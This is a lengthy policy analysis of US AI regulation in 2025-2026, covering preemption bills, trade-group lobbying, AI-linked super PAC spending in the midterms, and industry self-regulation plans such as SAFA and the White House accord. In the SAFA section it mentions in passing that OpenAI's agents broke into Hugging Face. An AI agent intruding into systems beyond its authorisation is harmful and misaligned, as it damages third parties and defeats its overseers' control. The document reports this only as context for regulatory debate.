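In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. CCIA and TechNet supported preemption, as did INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and telecoms companies, while Anthropic lobbied against the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in the annual defence bill that autumn but failed.

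President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so states could still enforce their laws unless Congress or a court stopped them.

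These attempts offered supporters of the states little in return. A federal ban without federal safety rules would also remove the threat that led companies to accept strict voluntary rules in the earlier illustration.

The Great American AI Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, offered more in exchange for preemption. It combined a three-year preemption with federal transparency rules similar to those in SB 53 and RAISE, and would have given CAISI $100 million a year. It would also have required developers to hire licensed auditors to judge both whether their precautions were adequate and whether they had followed them.

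Transformer called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether to accept preemption of state laws in exchange. Supporters argued that the country urgently needed federal expertise and that a better bill could take years. Critics feared that the draft would displace some child safety laws and stop states from strengthening their rules as models improved. Its political prospects were poor, as House Democrats signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

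In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. After a first look, the commentator thezvi described it in *AI #179 Part 2* as a federal version of SB 53 and RAISE, with an added power to order emergency shutdowns. Its preemption of state law would be permanent. A new under secretary of commerce would enforce the act, and thezvi warned that if this official chose not to act, neither the states nor anyone else could. He noted that the bill did not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. In June, Trahan's office had told Transformer that the bill, when introduced, would make companies do whatever their auditors considered necessary.

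A permanent ban on state laws would give the associations something they had long wanted. NetChoice had called for federal regulation when it requested a veto of RAISE, and Tech:NYC had praised New York's alignment with California "in the absence of federal action". But a trade group could support preemption and a national standard while trying to remove provisions for licensed auditors and emergency shutdowns.

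Neither bill appears to have become law by November 30, 2026. That day, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on advanced AI (Grande, 2026).

### Companies and associations in 2026

By then, some developers had become more willing than their associations to ask for binding rules. During a visit to Congress in July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was open to mandatory testing before release, although the "right version matters a lot". He also thought independent federal audits made sense, according to reporters quoted by thezvi. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it required outside evaluations. The company may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, or it may prefer one federal auditor to several state ones.

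In its June testimony, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, asked only for stronger voluntary channels. Its rule against lobbying and its need to satisfy four other members explain some of the difference.

The general trade groups kept fighting state bills even after individual developers called for federal rules. On August 25, CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto A 3411, which would require warnings on generative AI systems. It argued that unclear definitions would create uncertainty for businesses, much as associations had argued about RAISE. The request does not contradict what OpenAI and Anthropic said about advanced models, since A 3411 concerned notices to ordinary users.

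A company's support for a federal bill is easier to interpret when the bill would not preempt state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would leave state laws in place and require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis, with fines of about $20 million a day. A developer that backed it would be accepting a new duty without shedding any existing ones, which would be better evidence of its intentions than a general call for national rules.

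## Pooled money in elections

Trade groups lobby sitting legislators. AI companies, investors and executives also spend money to influence who gets elected, mostly through super PACs. Two networks of super PACs, one favoring lighter AI regulation and the other stricter, each spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. The first major target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

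### Donors instead of members

Members of a trade association pay dues, sit on its board and negotiate a position they can all accept. Donors to a super PAC, who can be individuals or companies, usually have no formal vote on how it spends their money, and those who dislike its choices can only stop giving. A super PAC can therefore act quickly and attack a politician by name, which an association with hundreds of members might find too divisive.

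Like a trade association, a super PAC lets rivals split the cost of pursuing a shared goal, such as a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and keep their names off the advertisements. Google and Meta, for example, both back one super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Meta also funds others that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California.

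### Leading the Future

Leading the Future (LTF) launched in August 2025 to promote a single federal framework for AI that would override state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

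The lead committee, Leading the Future, received $50.3 million between August and December 2025, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. An entity linked to the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

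Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave another $25 million in February 2026. By late November the network's committees had reported raising $80.8 million, about 93% of it from the firm and the Brockmans. This is an extreme case of the pattern Olson described, in which a few large contributors pay for something that benefits a whole industry. Relying on so few donors also makes LTF less of an industry body than its name suggests. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the Brockmans give in a personal capacity and that OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

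LTF has advertised larger sums than its filings show. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may consist of pledges and of gifts to Build American AI, a non-profit in the network that need not name its donors. Pledges can fall through, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift. But a large announced total can worry legislators even if some of the money never arrives.

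### Public First and its allies

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its non-profit, Public First Action, finances two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third, Public First PAC, supports both parties.

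Anthropic, the best-known funder, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that the money was for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but Public First Action can spend other donors' money on them because it no longer needs that money for its educational work. Anthropic's staff can donate without this restriction. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

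Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of its other donors are unknown. The two partisan super PACs had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, about 80% of it from Public First Action, according to figures in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on Defending Our Values. The network campaigns for more transparency from AI developers, but it is therefore less transparent about its own election money than LTF's super PACs are.

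A third set of groups wants to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and AI industry employees, and Democratic campaign veterans lead Tomorrow Together. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) classes both as populist because they object mainly to who controls AI.

### The Bores race

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy and safely Democratic part of Manhattan. LTF entered the race in November 2025 and released its first advertisement on December 10, the day after Governor Hochul sent legislators her weaker version of the RAISE Act. Bores was then negotiating the final text with her office while a well-funded group threatened his career, but the timing doesn't show that the campaign affected the talks.

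The advertisement, which was about AI regulation, accused Bores of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the funding claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruist movement, which Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

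Later LTF advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for accepting donations from its employees. The complaint was odd because one of LTF's own funders, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company over its work on immigration enforcement. LTF also attacked the help he was getting from rival super PACs. Josh Vlasto, one of LTF's two leaders, argued that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

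Press reports put AI-linked spending on the race at more than $27 million across both sides. Most of the money supported Bores. The table's figure for Think Big comes from Citation Needed, and the rest come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Committee | Funders | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | LTF | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Mainly Public First Action | For Bores | Over $13 million |
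| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |

A later report put Public First's spending at $15 million, which would bring the total to about $29 million. Neither total includes the at least $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Bores' main rival, Micah Lasher.

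Lasher won on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores' 35%. LTF's effect on the result is hard to judge. Lasher had the support of Hochul and of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and was the favourite from the start. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores' chance of winning rose from 10% when LTF entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national coverage and helped him raise money, so they may have made the result closer. But the odds also reflect the $19 million that other groups spent to help him, and he might have done better without LTF's advertisements.

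LTF gained little on policy from Lasher's win. He had supported the RAISE Act and promised to back a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat. Carson had told reporters a week earlier that Public First would "win either way".

LTF also lost some support because of the race. Brockman withdrew his second gift after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again.

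### The midterm results

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates LTF backed won seats, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, a win rate of 59% compared with LTF's 85%.

LTF did worst in competitive races. It backed Republicans in three competitive general elections, and all three lost, according to Gage. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where LTF spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, by Citation Needed's count. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

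Public First's results depended heavily on party. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, while its winning Democrats included two sponsors of state AI laws, Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally, so the party's popularity probably explains much of the difference.

Bores was the only candidate LTF spent money to defeat. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed far more candidates, and all of their general-election targets lost. Reports of "11 for 11" count one of them, the Ohio senator Jon Husted, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to a candidate backed by Guardrails Alliance. His defeat is better evidence that the group's money mattered, but it is only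 one case.

Reported spending varies with what each source counts. NDTV Profit reports at least $54 million for LTF and over $63 million for Public First, the latter based on the group's own figures. Federal filings show less because they leave out state races and some other costs. They list $37.3 million in independent expenditures (spending for or against a federal candidate without that candidate's involvement) by LTF's committees and $26.4 million by Public First's two partisan super PACs. Even these lower figures add up to more than five times the $12 million that the AI Safety Fund has had in total.

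### What a win rate leaves out

A committee can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. If it gives small sums to 90 certain winners and backs the losing candidates in ten close races, it can advertise a 90% success rate without having changed any result.

Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 contested ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

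Giving money to a safe candidate isn't necessarily a waste, since a grateful legislator may take the group's calls. But legislators don't always support the policies their funders want. LTF spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation that LTF's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. Other recipients, such as the California Democrat Jimmy Panetta, have expressed views closer to LTF's, but they may have held those views before LTF supported them. Measuring influence would require comparing how legislators voted with how they would have voted without the spending, and election results can't provide that comparison.

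### Influence through deterrence

A super PAC can also influence policy without spending anything. If legislators expect an attack for sponsoring a safety bill, some will weaken the bill or never introduce it. Suppose 100 legislators are each considering such a bill, and a super PAC has $40 million, enough to attack five of them at $8 million each. If each legislator considers a 5% chance of losing office too great a risk, none will introduce the bill and the super PAC will keep its money. Its win rate won't reflect this influence, because it won't have entered any races.

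Fairshake made this threat credible in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. LTF appears to have wanted to make a similar example of Bores, who warned that the campaign would deter other legislators. Larsen said he joined the race because of threats "to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation".

Deterrence works best if legislators believe they will be left alone when they cooperate. LTF had accepted the weaker RAISE Act that Hochul signed, according to Brown and colleagues, but it kept attacking Bores for another six months. Other sponsors could conclude that compromise would not protect them. That belief might discourage cautious legislators from sponsoring a bill, but it would give current sponsors less reason to accept the industry's amendments.

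The threat probably lost some force during 2026. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Sponsors whom LTF attacks can also expect help from Public First's spending. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 while LTF was running advertisements against Bores, and members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress a month after he lost. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so a legislator may now have more to fear from appearing close to the industry.

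LTF and Public First seem to have noticed the change in mood. They spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Another explanation is that money goes further in primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters have never heard of the candidates.

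None of this shows that deterrence has failed, because a bill that a legislator decided not to write leaves no public record. LTF ended the election with more than $20 million unspent, according to Gage, and says it will campaign again in 2028. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. LTF therefore needs to deter only 41 senators to stop a bill.

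## Industry bodies that write and enforce their own rules

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and the largest developers had begun to design rules for themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September, six companies signed a separate accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. So far, neither SAFA nor the accord has a stated penalty for a company that breaks the rules.

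### The plan for SAFA

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He expected the industry to provide most of the money because the tests would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The organisation could be a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. As an example of a self-regulator, he gave the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

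The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the draft won too little support inside the administration. In the Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives could have influenced officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. SAFA's lack of government oversight is therefore at least partly the government's choice.

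The three companies were already talking before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on September 12 for developers to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. SAFA would have four main tasks, by 李's account:

- support outside testing of models before release
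- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some people in the group doubt that it has the resources to test the most advanced models properly. They would like SAFA to add tests. It is unclear how the two would divide the work, or what would happen if one passed a model that the other failed.

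Membership and penalties are also undecided. The group expects to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first assessments. Its possible leaders include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser, it has considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If chosen, Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI while helping to govern its foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

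SAFA, which the companies had hoped to launch by early 2027, was still a plan in early December 2026. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public fears.

### Brokers, reactors and chemical plants

Other industries have tried self-regulation for decades. The table compares SAFA with three of the best-known cases.

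| Body | Government's role | Who can punish a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (stockbrokers) | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it | FINRA and the SEC | Regular penalties, some serious failures |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | A separate regulator licenses the same plants | Other members and the industry's insurer, informally; the regulator, by law | Large safety gains, with the regulator's help |
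| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | None in the programme itself | The trade association, which rarely used its power | No faster cuts in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| SAFA | None planned | Undecided | Not yet launched |

FINRA was formed in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began work in 1939 under a 1938 act of Congress. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must join. FINRA can fine members, suspend them or bar them from the business, and the SEC can review both its rules and its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court decided that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court was concerned about a private body using government power without a government check. SAFA would have the same problem if Congress made membership compulsory.

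Government supervision did not prevent the worst failure of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on Nasdaq, the association's own stock market, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for the shares of many large companies. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits, and the association separated its regulatory staff from its market business.

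FINRA's public records of brokers' misconduct also let outsiders check on the industry, and they show that FINRA does not always remove the people responsible. A 2019 study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the records and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers whose firms caught them lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

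The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn how their peers did, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

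The political scientist Joseph Rees called the institute's members "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He also stressed the role of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's criticism carried far more weight after that. It took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

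Reactors became safer and more reliable in the institute's first two decades. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one, while average output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the commission had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, plant owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, and there were no non-members to compare with.

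Responsible Care offers a better test because many chemical companies never joined. American chemical makers adopted the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other subjects, but for more than a decade the programme did not require outside inspectors to check that they did.

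Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in a 2000 paper, using factories' reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They compared each factory's toxic pollution with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

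Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this conclusion. Using data up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised factories' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar factories outside the programme. But in a second study they estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%. An explosion embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow chemical leak may go unnoticed. If developers behave the same way, SAFA would do more to prevent break-ins by AI agents than to reduce gradual harms, such as users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

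### How SAFA measures up

These cases suggest that self-regulation works best when members cannot easily leave, inspectors can see what members are doing, members lose more by breaking the rules than by following them, and a government regulator can step in. It also helps if one member's failure hurts every member.

An AI developer's reputation depends partly on how other developers behave. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the whole industry came under more pressure. But nuclear power companies in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they could send engineers into one another's plants without helping a competitor. Google would be far less willing to let OpenAI's engineers examine an unreleased model. SAFA would therefore need inspectors from outside its member companies, but many qualified people have worked for one of them.

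Obeying the rules is also expensive. Suppose a failed safety test would delay a model by two months and cost its developer $400 million. If SAFA had a 50% chance of catching the developer releasing the model anyway, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make waiting cheaper. A voluntary association is unlikely to collect such a fine. It could expel the developer instead, but the developer could still sell its model, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

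Expulsion from SAFA would be a stronger threat if other organizations made membership valuable. Banks and manufacturers could refuse to buy models without SAFA's approval, insurers could charge uncertified developers more, and governments could require certification in their contracts. Nothing public suggests that SAFA has arranged any of this. Smaller developers might also object, because they could then need a certificate controlled by three competitors to win customers.

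No regulator backs SAFA, and one of its planned founders has argued that voluntary cooperation is inadequate. On November 30, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

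SAFA could still be useful before such a law exists. Its rules on reporting incidents may be the most valuable part, because companies can count and compare incidents without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The public would benefit more if SAFA published at least a summary of the incidents, since FINRA's open records have let researchers find problems that FINRA's staff might prefer to play down. A regulator could also take over SAFA's tests later. But legislators might treat SAFA as a reason not to pass a law, which would ease the pressure on its members to accept strict rules.

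### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, are not among the signatories. The accord takes up one page and has four layers, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

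- "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them

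The signatories also agreed to meet to develop safety standards. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. Companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence tests or audit method, and companies need not publish the results. A company could therefore announce that it had passed an audit without revealing what the auditor had examined.

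The White House later gave the accord more structure. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, task force members met the companies' representatives, and the two sides agreed on the deadlines below, which come from a White House statement that Reuters quoted.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
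| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas |
| January 31, 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments are easier to check than the accord itself, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. They are less useful for judging quality, because by the end of December a company only has to announce how it will introduce the technical controls, and the statement does not specify what the minimum standards must contain. The companies will apparently write those standards themselves. The promise about board committees is weaker still, because companies only promise to aim to hold a meeting, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept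 its promise.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the large developers, argues that the accord asks for nothing new because every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The December deadlines are at least partial evidence against this. A company that already had a suitable external auditor would not need a month to hire one, although some companies may just be replacing an informal arrangement with a contract.

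The government may have more power over the signatories than the accord's wording suggests. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly makes these commitments and then breaks them. The FTC can already punish businesses for deceiving customers. It would have a strong case against a company that claimed to have an independent auditor but had none. A case about whether controls were "robust" would be much harder to win because nobody has defined the word, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

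Cato, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also sees the companies' freedom to choose auditors as an advantage because it avoids a slow government licensing system. But an auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Good evidence supports this concern, although auditors also have an interest in keeping out cheaper competitors.

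### Who should choose the auditors

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator and published the results in 2013. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

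Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe, but the extra judgement in AI audits would give a friendly auditor more room to please a client.

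SAFA could copy much of this design. Members could pay into a shared fund, and SAFA could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. This would protect an honest auditor from losing a client after a bad report. A second team could repeat a sample of tests. However, three companies would still control the body that assigned the work, unless they gave the task to an independent board.

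Another approach is to have the government license private regulators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set targets, such as an acceptable level of accidents, and license private organisations to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations but could choose which. The organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets.

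The theory depends on the government noticing failure. If the government can measure accidents, a lenient private regulator will eventually lose its licence. But if the worst outcome is a rare catastrophe, every regulator may look successful for years, and developers will prefer the one with the weakest requirements. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold complex mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. The government could instead judge private regulators by repeating some of their tests, but it would then need some of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

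California legislators considered two bills along these lines. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. An early version would have had the attorney general choose the organisations and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Supporters saw this protection as a way to get developers to accept oversight voluntarily.

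The legal protection that SB 813 offered certified developers was also its main weakness. A certificate from a lenient organisation would protect a developer as well as one from a strict organisation, at least until the state withdrew its approval of the lenient one. Injured people would also find it harder to win compensation, and lawsuits are one way that courts and the public learn what a company knew. The bill would have been safer if certification had reduced only punitive damages, leaving developers to pay for the harm they caused.

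Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would instead have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would let a buyer or journalist see who had approved a model and whether others had complained, though it would not prove that an auditor was competent. The two bills could have complemented each other, since private certification needs some way to identify bad certifiers. Neither bill became law in 2025.

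### The antitrust problem

SAFA's founders also face a legal risk because they are competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually permit joint technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. They treat agreements to fix prices or limit output much more harshly, often without considering whether the companies had a good reason.

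A safety purpose does not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether to exempt an industry.

Companies can also use safety standards to block a rival's product. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest of these makers could be liable under antitrust law. A standards body can reduce this risk by letting competitors and customers take part, publishing the reasons for its decisions and hearing appeals.

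Cooperation can also slow safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share research and patents, so none of them had a reason to introduce the equipment first. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. An AI body that required members to adopt safeguards at the same pace could have a similar effect.

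The risk to SAFA depends on what its members agree to do. The table gives a rough ranking, though a court would look at the details.

| Joint act | Likely risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test methods that anyone may use | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
| Exchange reports of safety incidents | Low to moderate | The reports could reveal prices or release plans |
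| Require a certificate that customers come to rely on | Moderate | The founders could set terms that exclude competitors |
| Agree to delay releases or limit models' abilities | High | Customers would have fewer or weaker products to choose from |

Developers increasingly want to do what the last row describes. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. A company may generally make such a decision alone. If three rivals privately agreed on the same six weeks, the pause would be easier to keep because each would know it could slow down without losing customers to the other two. That assurance would also make the agreement look like a cartel.

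Some existing protections would help with the less risky activities. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and in 2014 it and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law. But customers and competitors can still sue, and can win three times their losses. A 2004 law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the government, but it does not protect the companies that take part. It also requires the organisation to balance different interests, which SAFA might struggle to show with three founders from the same business.

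Only Congress could give developers a dependable antitrust waiver for a joint slowdown. A narrow waiver could cover safety tests and pauses but exclude prices, customers and wages. It could also expire after a few years and require a government official to attend the developers' meetings. A broad waiver would be dangerous because companies could use it to agree on delays that suited their product plans and describe them as precautions.

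Several officials and competitors suspect the large developers' motives. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described their safety campaign as an attempt to use compliance costs to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals for binding rules "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot.

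These critics are right that a fixed cost hurts small companies most. A $5 million audit would equal 0.05% of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion, but 10% for one that earned $50 million. An exemption for small developers, like the one in SB 53, removes much of this burden, but it does less for a medium-sized developer, which may be just large enough to need an audit but too small to have had any say in the standard. Gomez's complaint that outsiders should help write the rules is therefore harder to answer than the complaint about costs.

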